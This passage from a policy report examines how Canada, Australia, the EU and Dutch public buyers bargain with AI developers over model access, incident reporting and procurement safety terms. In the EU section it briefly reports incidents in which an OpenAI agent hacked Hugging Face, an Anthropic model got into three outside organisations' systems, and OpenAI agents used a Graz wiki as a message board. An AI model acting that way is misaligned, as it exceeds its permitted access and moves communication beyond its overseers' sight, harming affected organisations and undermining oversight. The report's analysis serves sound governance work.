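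Canada started from a far stronger position with Cohere, which is based in Toronto and to which federal money matters. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* reports that the company had received C$240 million under a federal computing programme. Its annual revenue was then running at about C$138 million. The federal support therefore equalled about 21 months of Cohere's sales, whereas the illustrative £100 million British contract would equal less than a day of Anthropic's.

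Canada and Cohere signed a memorandum in June 2025, alongside Cohere's memorandum with the UK. The company would help "transform" government operations with AI and build data centres in Canada. It would also work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute to research AI's practical risks and better security safeguards for models. In August two ministers signed another memorandum with Cohere. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) describes it as exploring uses of AI across the public service and building up Canada's ability to export AI.

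The August memorandum is not binding. According to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*, a spokesperson for AI minister Evan Solomon said the government had not yet awarded Cohere any contracts through it. She added that considering home-grown technology for public use helped to build its credibility abroad. Canada was thus openly endorsing Cohere, and in return it mainly wanted the company to succeed.

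Apart from the joint research, the published accounts mention no safety commitment. Cohere's models are less capable than the leading American ones, so testing them before release was less urgent. But a government paying for a company's computing power could easily have asked for incident reports or a security standard for model weights. Ministers may not have wanted to burden a national champion. If so, more bargaining power over a developer does little for safety when the government also wants that developer to grow quickly.

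Buying from Cohere gives Canada a security benefit because the US government can't cut off a Canadian company's model as directly as it cut off Anthropic's in June 2026. The US could still restrict the American chips that the model runs on.

### OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over messages about violence. Its staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

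Ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, warned that the government would make changes itself if the company didn't do so very quickly. Within days OpenAI sent Solomon a letter promising to refer more cases to the police, set up a direct contact with Canadian police forces, and get better at catching banned users who open new accounts. It also said that under its new rules it would have reported the attacker's account.

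These are specific written promises, but a letter imposes no penalty for breaking them, and the public can't easily check whether OpenAI is keeping them because referrals to the police are confidential. They also have a downside for users, because a company that reports more people will report more who were only venting or writing fiction.

The threat of legislation probably helped to produce OpenAI's commitments. The company had eight months to reconsider the account before the shooting, but wrote the letter within days of meeting the ministers. However, it also faced public grief, damaging press coverage and the prospect of lawsuits, any of which could have persuaded it to act. The direct contact with Canadian police is the part most clearly due to Canadian pressure, since OpenAI otherwise had little reason to single out Canada.

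### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. In its post about Australia, Anthropic wrote that "early access and technical information sharing" with institutes in the US, UK and Japan have helped governments form an independent view of AI. Japan may therefore get models before release, but Anthropic was describing all three institutes together, so the early access could be mainly for the British and American ones. Anthropic also wrote that its Australian arrangement "mirrors" these three, though the Australian memorandum doesn't mention access.

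South Korea's institute is not on Anthropic's list. It cooperates with the US institute under the October 2025 technology deal, but that deal is between governments and gives the Korean institute no right to access a developer's models.

### Purchasing, sites or public anger

| | In writing | Delivered | Pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and Cohere, 2025 | Joint safety research; AI for public services; data centres | No contracts through the August memorandum when it was signed | Federal money and endorsement |
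| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges; compliance with data centre expectations | A$3 million of credits for research | Energy, land and ministers' goodwill |
| Canada and OpenAI, February 2026 | More referrals to police; a direct police contact | New referral rules, according to OpenAI | Eight deaths and a threat of legislation |
| Australia and OpenAI, September–October 2026 | Work on disclosure; money for cyber defences; a task force | A review of past tests; notices to over 100 organisations | Public anger, an inquiry and a planned law |

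Allies gained the most specific safety terms after an incident. This fits the bargaining formula, because an incident worsens the developer's outside option. A developer that refuses a request in an ordinary month loses very little, but one that refuses after a scandal may face a harsher law, lose the chance to build data centres and damage its sales elsewhere. Australia offered data-centre sites and gained one firm term, which concerned the sites themselves. Canada gained some research through purchasing, but from a company that already wanted to please it.

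Four cases can't settle the matter, particularly as both incidents involved OpenAI and neither memorandum did. Ministers also demanded changes to OpenAI's conduct after the incidents, whereas in the memoranda they mostly asked for investment and help with public services. Australia's experience with clause 3.3 suggests that asking matters, because when officials wanted a firm commitment on data centres, they got one in three weeks.

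Australia could probably have obtained a commitment to incident reporting as well. The subject was on the agenda for its safety meeting with Anthropic. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee in October that the company would report any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". A clause to that effect in April would have placed almost no burden on Anthropic. It wouldn't have bound OpenAI, but Australia could then have asked every other developer for the same promise before an incident occurred.

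Governments can't plan on a scandal, and the promises that follow one mostly address the failure that prompted it. OpenAI agreed to notify police and hacked agencies sooner, but not to let Canada or Australia test a model before release, or to hold one back. Australia's law could go further, but the government still has to write it, and by 2027 voters may be less angry. Developers who welcomed mandatory reporting in October will have plenty of time to argue about what counts as an incident, and whether an "independent evaluation" must happen before a model's release or can happen afterwards.

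## How EU law changes the negotiation over access

The EU already has a law much like the one Australia is planning. Its AI Act applies to frontier developers wherever they are based, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to their models and fine them for refusing. Less than six weeks later, the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 after months of asking for it. Anthropic had offered ENISA access two months before the Commission's powers began, so the law may not be the reason ENISA got it.

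### Which models the Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Recent frontier models almost certainly exceed that threshold. The Commission can also decide that a model belongs in this category, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

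The rules are less clear for models not yet on the market. The legal definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, leaves out models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before launch. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that the rules can still apply when a company uses a model internally for something essential to a product it sells.

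This uncertainty mattered for Mythos, which Anthropic supplied in spring 2026 only to selected organisations, most of them American. The company could therefore have argued that Mythos wasn't on the EU market. A developer that refuses to supply Europe might not be subject to the law that Europe would use to get access to its model.

### The developer's duties and the Commission's powers

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

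- evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including tests in which people attack it to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from cyberattack.

The last of these is a binding security term of a kind Britain's memoranda lack, although the law requires only an "adequate" level of protection. These duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

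None of the four duties in Article 55 requires a developer to let a public body test its model. Regulators' power to test models comes from Article 92, although The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* attributes it to Article 55. The Commission's online text of the Act sets out the Commission's powers over developers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

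| Article | What the Commission may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must give its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, and request access to it | Information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce risks must follow an Article 92 evaluation that raised serious concern |
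| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent, and the company has had a chance to respond |

The European Commission has rights over AI developers that AISI lacks. For access under Article 92, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it ask for a model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. If it finds an apparent breach and the danger is urgent, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

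Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern paperwork, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which covers systemic risk. If a developer neglected its duties on systemic risk, the Commission would have to evaluate the model first, restrict its sale or impose a fine. The omission may be a drafting error, but the developer's lawyers would probably notice it.

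Article 101 of the EU AI Act lists refusal of access among the breaches that can be fined up to 3% of turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such lower limit.

The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but left these four articles unchanged. It also strengthened the AI Office's control over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. For those products, the office can inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties until the company complies.

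The ordinary fine is smaller than it sounds for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because it depends on the previous year's turnover. If Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about four times the $1.4 billion it took in during that year's third quarter, the most the Commission could fine it in 2026 would be about $170 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was more than that per day. The limit will rise sharply in 2027, because revenue from the third quarter of 2026 alone adds $510 million to it. For now, losing European sales is probably a bigger threat to Anthropic than the fine.

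### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is worded generally, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a more detailed General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is meant for models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter must write a framework setting out how it will measure risks and which ones it will accept. It must also give the AI Office a report on each new model, describing the tests, the remaining risks and the safeguards. It must consider four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as one it has already assessed or it can't find anyone qualified.

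The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. By comparison, OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 lets companies rely on the Code to show that they are meeting their duties. Non-signatories have to show this some other way. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to ask non-signatories for more information.

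The Code resembles the 2024 Seoul commitments, but a regulator can now ask whether a company kept its promises and fine it for breaching the duties behind them. The Code's legal force is still limited, as the Digital Omnibus states that following a code doesn't create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law. The AI Office also mainly receives documents under the Code, so it can test a model itself only under Article 92 or by invitation.

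### Five months without Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI had early access but no EU body did. The Commission asked for access over the following weeks. On 6 May the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the model. Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told the committee that her office had held talks with Anthropic without getting access.

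The same month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. According to The Next Web, they thought EU cybersecurity rules weren't ready for the new AI hacking tools and wanted ENISA to have access. By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in Schaefer (2026), *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. LaCasse quotes him warning that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

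OpenAI saw an opportunity and offered the Commission a new model that was good at finding security flaws. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now runs OpenAI's dealings with governments. Schaefer identifies the model as GPT-5.5-Cyber and reports that OpenAI was also sharing it with European businesses and governments. The offer made Anthropic look unhelpful and introduced OpenAI to officials and utilities that might later become customers.

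Anthropic may not have been free to make the same offer. The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, a Bloomberg story from 28 May, describes Commission officials travelling to San Francisco to ask for the model. One person familiar with the plans said access would probably need the US government's approval. The White House had recently rejected Anthropic's proposal to supply Mythos to several dozen more organisations.

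That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who said the European side needed "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access".

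They were still working on this when the US export order of 12 June stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. On 1 July, the day after Washington withdrew the order, the Commission said that the offer had not yet led to access and that it would "intensify" its talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

On 10 September, 156 days after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, a spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had come out a week earlier.

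No public evidence suggests that ENISA had either model before its release, whereas AISI tested Astra before launch. By September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and neither the company nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received. The configuration affects what ENISA can learn from its tests, because a version with more safeguards may refuse to carry out the attacks it wants to study.

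### Did the law produce the access?

The argument for crediting the law is that Anthropic could anticipate the Commission's powers when it made its offer. Regnier had already said the Commission would insist on access from August. As a member of Glasswing, ENISA would use Mythos on terms Anthropic had negotiated, whereas holding out risked a formal demand for the weights, with the company's logs switched off.

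In the bargaining formula, the Act improved the EU's outside option and worsened Anthropic's. If talks failed before August, the EU got nothing, but from August it could order access and fine the company for refusing. Anthropic's legal position also weakened on 1 July, when Fable 5 returned to the market worldwide. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so Anthropic would have struggled to argue that the underlying model wasn't on sale in the EU.

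However, the delay seems to have had more to do with the US government than with Anthropic's reluctance. One of Bloomberg's sources said in May that the company was urgently trying to expand access in Europe. British banks were held up at the same time, and Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with the US government even after the export order ended. If American permission was the obstacle, the threat of a European fine could have done little to remove it.

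OpenAI's behaviour is also hard to explain by legal pressure alone. It offered the Commission a cyber model in May, almost three months before anyone could fine it, and ENISA had access to Astra in September. Both companies' arrangements began as offers, and the Commission hasn't said whether either resulted from pressure.

The choice of ENISA is another reason to doubt that the Commission used its power to evaluate models under Article 92. That article gives the power to the Commission and its AI Office, which can appoint independent experts to help. If the Commission had used it, the AI Office would probably be running the tests. ENISA's findings also wouldn't be enough by themselves to support an order to reduce risks under Article 93, because such an order has to follow an Article 92 evaluation.

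The AI Office was also poorly placed to carry out a threat. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, puts the number at 38, well under half of AISI's technical staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for the EU's supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. But the office has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

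Developers seem to care about this kind of expertise. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, and that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while AISI had a proven record. The Act probably encouraged Anthropic to reach an agreement with ENISA, but AISI's record and Washington's consent better explain who got the model and when.

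The law could matter more the next time Washington informally asks a developer to keep a model from Europeans. If the model is already on the EU market and the Commission has formally requested access, the developer would risk a fine by agreeing to Washington's request. For Anthropic in 2026, the maximum fine would be about $170 million, roughly what an 18-day shutdown of its best models might cost. If Anthropic were certain of the full fine, it would be better off refusing Washington unless it thought refusal would almost certainly lead to such a shutdown. It would have less reason to refuse if the Commission seemed unlikely to act. Like a contract, the threat of a fine would not help against an American legal order.

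### Which powers the Commission had used by December 2026

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission made its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies with systemic-risk models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which weren't already talking informally to the AI Office. At that stage the Commission wouldn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

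Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that by October the AI Office had written to both companies about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into three outside organisations' systems. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, possibly because the OpenAI agent was in a test environment rather than working for a customer.

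It is unclear whether the first companies had to answer the Commission's requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, says the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Digital Omnibus's new rules for AI products, a company may decline a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which covers models, has no separate category for simple requests and requires the developer to supply what the Commission asks for.

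The duty to report incidents has also had some effect. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it on time. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

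As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have used its stronger powers. There is no public record of it demanding access to a model under Article 92, ordering a measure under Article 93 or fining a developer under Article 101. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, but he announced no action. The information requests could still lead to a formal test, because Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when a developer's answers aren't enough to show that it is obeying the law.

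## What European public buyers can write into AI contracts

A hospital or ministry that buys an AI model can set conditions in its contract, although it can't use the Commission's powers under the AI Act. Between 2018 and 2023, Dutch public bodies used such conditions to get Microsoft and Google to change how they handle personal data, and both companies extended some of the changes to customers around the world. No European government appears to have done the same for the safety of a frontier model.

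### When a buyer can still negotiate

The EU's 2014 procurement directive controls when a public body may negotiate terms with suppliers. In an ordinary open tender, the body publishes its terms with the invitation to bid and can't bargain over them afterwards, though a developer that dislikes a term can decline to bid. In a negotiated procedure, which the directive allows for complex or innovative purchases, the two sides can negotiate most terms until the final bids, but not the minimum requirements or the criteria for choosing a winner.

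A public body that buys directly from a developer has the most freedom to set terms before it publishes the tender, when it can ask several companies what they would accept. If it buys through a cloud company, a framework agreement has often already set the main terms, so the body can only add detail when it places an order.

Public buyers have even less room to negotiate over office software. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Word, Outlook and Teams that runs largely on OpenAI's models, is an add-on to a licence that most public bodies already hold. They can negotiate when they renew the licence, or refuse to switch the assistant on.

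The directive also requires every condition to be linked to the subject of the contract. A ministry can ask for proof that independent testers examined the model it is buying, because the directive lets buyers consider how a supplier makes a product. But it can't ask the developer to promise never to release a dangerous model to anyone, even though commitments like that would do the most for people other than the buyer, because they concern the company's general policy.

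Equal treatment is the other main limit. If a ministry accepted only tests by Britain's AISI, a developer that AISI had never tested could complain. The ministry would be safer asking for a test by AISI or an equally competent body. It can also reward safety when it scores bids. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* suggests that authorities will probably give more weight to bidders who understand a system's effects on fundamental rights and have good ways to reduce the risks.

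A substantial change to a contract after its award normally requires a new tender. A stricter safety duty that the supplier accepts for no extra money would probably not count as substantial, since it doesn't make the contract more favourable to the supplier. So a buyer that discovers a problem during a contract can usually ask for better terms, as the Dutch did.

### The EU's model clauses

Buyers can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to a contract as a schedule, instead of drafting everything themselves. The clauses are a working document, not official policy, and mostly follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A company reselling another firm's model could meet only some of the clauses' requirements on its own.

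| Subject | What the supplier must do | What a reseller would need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep the analysis up to date | The model's known weaknesses, and notice of changes to it |
| Testing | Test before delivery against thresholds fixed in advance, and in the buyer's own environment on request | Results of tests during development |
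| Documentation | Describe the training data, computing power and design choices, and supply signed test reports | Nearly all of it |
| Audit | Accept a yearly audit, with staff interviews and access to premises | Permission to inspect the developer |
| Security | Take agreed measures against tampering, manipulated inputs and leaks | Protection of the training process and the model's weights |

A reseller can keep logs, test the finished service and give the buyer's staff a way to stop it. But the clause on training data assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. A cloud company reselling OpenAI's model doesn't have that access, so it would have to refuse the clause, make a promise it can't keep, or get OpenAI to sign matching terms. The AI Act makes developers give some documentation to companies that build on their models, but much less than these clauses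 require.

The audit clause is the strongest. If the auditor finds a defect and the supplier doesn't fix it within a reasonable deadline, the supplier is automatically in default. The buyer may also publish the auditor's conclusions. The buyer pays for the audit and must normally cover the supplier's reasonable costs, though not if the supplier turns out to have broken the terms. None of Britain's memoranda gives the government comparable rights.

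Other clauses are weaker. Risks that remain after the supplier's precautions need only be "judged to be acceptable by the Supplier". Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the annex on accuracy is blank and the one on security almost blank. He expects most buyers to lack the skill to fill them in, so suppliers will end up writing their own requirements. O'Connell also notes in *Beyond the Buzzwords* that procurement officers have to turn the clauses into technical specifications themselves. A blank annex also leaves auditors with no standard to check the supplier against.

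The clauses also cover only the system the buyer uses, and only for the buyer's intended purpose or a misuse the supplier could foresee. They wouldn't apply if the same model helped someone else attack a power station. An assistant for drafting letters isn't usually high-risk, so its buyer would probably start with the Commission's lighter version of the clauses. When Sanchez-Graells reviewed the first edition in 2023, that version had no standard clause on audits or on correcting faults.

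There is little sign that anyone has used the clauses to buy a frontier model. On its *Procurement of AI* page, the European Commission invites public bodies to pilot them and send feedback, and offers translations into every EU language, but it lists no contract that contains them. The EU's decision in July 2026 to postpone its high-risk rules gives buyers a new reason to use the clauses, since a contract can impose similar duties on a supplier before the rules apply.

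### How the Dutch government changed Microsoft's terms

The best evidence that a smaller buyer can change a global supplier's terms comes from office software. SLM Rijk, the strategic vendor management team in the Dutch justice ministry, negotiates with Microsoft for about 300,000 government workstations, including those of the police, the courts and the tax authority. In 2018 it hired a consultancy, Privacy Company, to examine how Microsoft Office handled civil servants' data.

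Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* reports that Office was secretly sending information about individual users to Microsoft's servers in the US. Microsoft recorded between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event, and 20 to 30 engineering teams worked with them. It might record that somebody had pressed backspace several times in a row, or collect the sentences around a word they had looked up in the spelling checker. Customers could neither see the data nor switch off the collection. The consultants identified eight high risks to people's privacy.

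On 26 October 2018 Microsoft agreed to change its products so that Dutch officials could use them lawfully, and to submit the changes for checking in April 2019. In the meantime, departments were to block the data flows with temporary settings that Microsoft had supplied. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2018) said that if the changes weren't good enough, SLM Rijk would reconsider its position and might ask the data protection authority to take enforcement action. The letter did not threaten to stop using Microsoft, although later accounts sometimes say it did.

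Microsoft delivered the new version on time and it passed the tests. In a second letter, the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2019) told parliament that the original data collection had not complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The ministry also described new contract terms, agreed in May 2019, under which Microsoft could no longer use the data for profiling, market research or advertising unless the Dutch state asked for this in writing. The state could have Microsoft audited every year and would publish a summary. According to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019), the number of purposes for which Microsoft could use the data fell from eight to three.

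The agreement didn't yet cover Windows 10 or the mobile versions of Office, and the consultants found that at least three iPhone apps were sending usage data to an American marketing company. SLM Rijk told departments to avoid the mobile apps and the browser version for the time being. A year later, Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* (2020) reported that Microsoft had promised measures against six high risks in those products. The Dutch knew about these problems only because they kept testing after their first success.

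Business customers everywhere got the new privacy settings in 2019, but at first only Dutch central government had the new contract terms. That November, Microsoft's *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* (2019) announced that the company would offer terms based on the Dutch ones to all its commercial customers worldwide from early 2020. Privacy Company's *Microsoft improves privacy terms for Office for all organisations* (2019) notes that existing customers would have to negotiate an amendment to get these terms. SLM Rijk kept its own terms until it could check whether the global version was as good.

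Dutch purchasing power doesn't explain this result. The 300,000 Dutch workstations equalled about 0.17% of the more than 180 million monthly users Microsoft reported for its business versions of Office 365 in spring 2019, a share about as small as Britain's in the earlier Anthropic example. But the GDPR had applied throughout the EU since May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or about $4.4 billion for Microsoft at the time. Any European regulator could have read the Dutch audit and opened a case.

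### Google and the start of the school year

The negotiations with Google are clearer evidence of what a legal threat adds, because Dutch schools and universities first tried bargaining without one. Their purchasing cooperatives, SIVON and SURF, had an audit that found ten high privacy risks in Google's education software, but by March 2021 a first round of talks had dealt with only two of them.

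The cooperatives then asked the data protection authority for advice. On 31 May the authority told schools to stop using the software before the new school year if Google couldn't solve the problems. About half of Dutch primary schools used the software and would have had to replace it over the summer holiday. By 8 June Google had said it was committed to meeting the GDPR's requirements, according to a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2021).

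Ten weeks after the authority's warning, Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021) reported that Google had agreed to measures for all the remaining risks. Google would use data on pupils' and teachers' activity in the service for three fixed purposes, instead of 17 that it could change. It would also publish more about the data it collected and develop a more private version of its Chromebook laptops.

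Google might have conceded some of this anyway, because talks were already under way. But it moved much faster once it faced losing its Dutch school customers on a set date. Carrying out the threat would have hurt the schools badly, but it was still credible because the authority had made it and the schools could not easily waive it.

Google took another two years to deliver everything. Writing for the company in *Google Workspace earns Dutch government's stamp of approval*, Schoonis and Venables (2023) said the improvements would benefit its customers globally. The more private Chromebook mode would arrive in the Netherlands in August 2023 and in other countries later.

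### When the buyer is the one breaking the law

In May 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, opened an investigation into the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365. On 8 March 2024 the EDPS found that the Commission had broken the institutions' data protection rules and ordered it to correct this. Among other things, the Commission had until December to stop certain data transfers to countries without adequate protection.

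The order bound only the Commission, but the Commission couldn't comply unless Microsoft changed its service and contract, so it had a strong reason to insist on those changes. *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025) cites amendments to the data protection terms in the licence that EU institutions share. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025, 16 months after its decision, because it accepted the measures that the Commission and Microsoft had taken or scheduled (EDPS, *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection*, 2025).

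A buyer under such an order is in an unusually good bargaining position because it can truthfully tell the supplier that it isn't allowed to continue on the old terms, however inconvenient stopping would be.

### Whether the method would work for model safety

Privacy law gives public bodies that position because it puts duties on the organisation that uses the software as well as the company that makes it. The AI Act's rules on frontier models fall on the developer, so if OpenAI neglected its duty to assess systemic risk, a Dutch ministry could legally keep using ChatGPT.

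A government could commit itself by forbidding departments to use any frontier model that independent evaluators hadn't tested. The rule would have to apply to every supplier, and developers might doubt that ministers would enforce it against a product government staff relied on. A buyer could also threaten to involve the regulator, as SLM Rijk did, by sending worrying test results to the AI Office.

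Safety terms are harder to audit than privacy terms. For privacy, Privacy Company could study the data leaving computers it controlled. A buyer can test how a model responds to dangerous requests, but it can't see from outside how the developer trained the model, how well it guards the weights or what it does with unreleased versions. The audit clause in the EU's template would help, but only if a developer signed it.

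When the Dutch government body SLM Rijk assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024, it tried to cover other fundamental rights as well as privacy. *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) explains that SLM Rijk halted this part because the method didn't suit a general-purpose AI system, and that it would look for guidance from bodies including the AI Office. AISI has better methods for testing dangerous abilities, but they don't measure how an office assistant might affect people's rights.

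The privacy part went better. In December 2024, SLM Rijk found four high risks and advised that departments couldn't yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR, although small, controlled pilots could continue. Microsoft had made no concrete commitments by then, but it later promised in a letter to give SLM Rijk more detail by 4 April 2025 on the data Copilot processes (Microsoft). In September 2025, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* reported that two of the four risks had fallen to medium and the other two to low.

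One of the remaining risks concerns the AI's output. PPC Land describes tests in which Copilot invented information about individuals, including academic papers that didn't exist. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so the Dutch had grounds to object under privacy law. That addresses a small part of model safety, since the GDPR doesn't cover a model that gives accurate instructions for a cyberattack.

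*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser's account for Microsoft of a May 2026 reassessment, confirms that the accuracy risk was still medium. It also describes a filter that keeps Copilot from judging employees on the basis of their workplace messages. The filter does limit what the product will do, but Microsoft says it introduced it in dialogue with works councils, which represent employees, around the world, so the Dutch negotiators can't claim credit for it. Privacy Company's 2025 assessment treated Copilot's filters as partly a problem, because customers couldn't adjust them or turn them off.

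The Dutch have a central negotiator, SLM Rijk, which already deals with Microsoft, Google and Amazon and could ask them to pass safety terms on to the developers. When Microsoft and Google improved privacy, they could change a setting or a contract once and offer it to every customer, and the improvement helped them sell. A request for incident reports or test results would be similar, but a request to postpone a release would not. No rule obliges a ministry to stop buying if the developer refuses.

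### The German and French purchases

Neither of Europe's most prominent public-sector AI deals is known to contain a safety term of this kind. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees that they planned to launch in 2026. It would run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology. In the announcement by SAP (2025), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised high standards of "sovereignty, data privacy, regulatory compliance, and operational resilience". These are security terms that depend largely on how the service is hosted.

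OpenAI also promised a service in line with "German values of trust and safety", without defining them. The companies don't appear to have published a contract. A German ministry that wanted a safety term would have to get it through SAP, which would need OpenAI's agreement for terms covering the model and Microsoft's for terms covering parts of the cloud.

France mainly buys from a domestic developer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. The ministry stressed control over data and technology, and doesn't appear to have published the terms. A safety clause would be especially useful here, because the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. The French government is also better placed than most buyers to ask for one, because it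 is both Mistral's home government and an important customer. But it wants its national developer to grow, as Canada does with Cohere.

Both governments could ask for more without breaching procurement law. They could require prompt notice of any serious incident involving the model they use. OpenAI has already promised such notice to organisations its agents affect. They could also ask for a summary of the safety report that the developer gives the AI Office, and for the right to end the contract without penalty if the Commission restricts the model.

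They could also refuse automatic upgrades. Suppliers often replace a model with a newer version during a contract, and a ministry could insist on keeping the old version for, say, 60 days while it tests the new one or waits for AISI's results. The developer would have to keep the old version running a little longer, but it could still launch the new one everywhere else on schedule. The clause would give the ministry its own period of pre-deployment testing, but it would not protect people outside the ministry from any harm the new model caused in the meantime.

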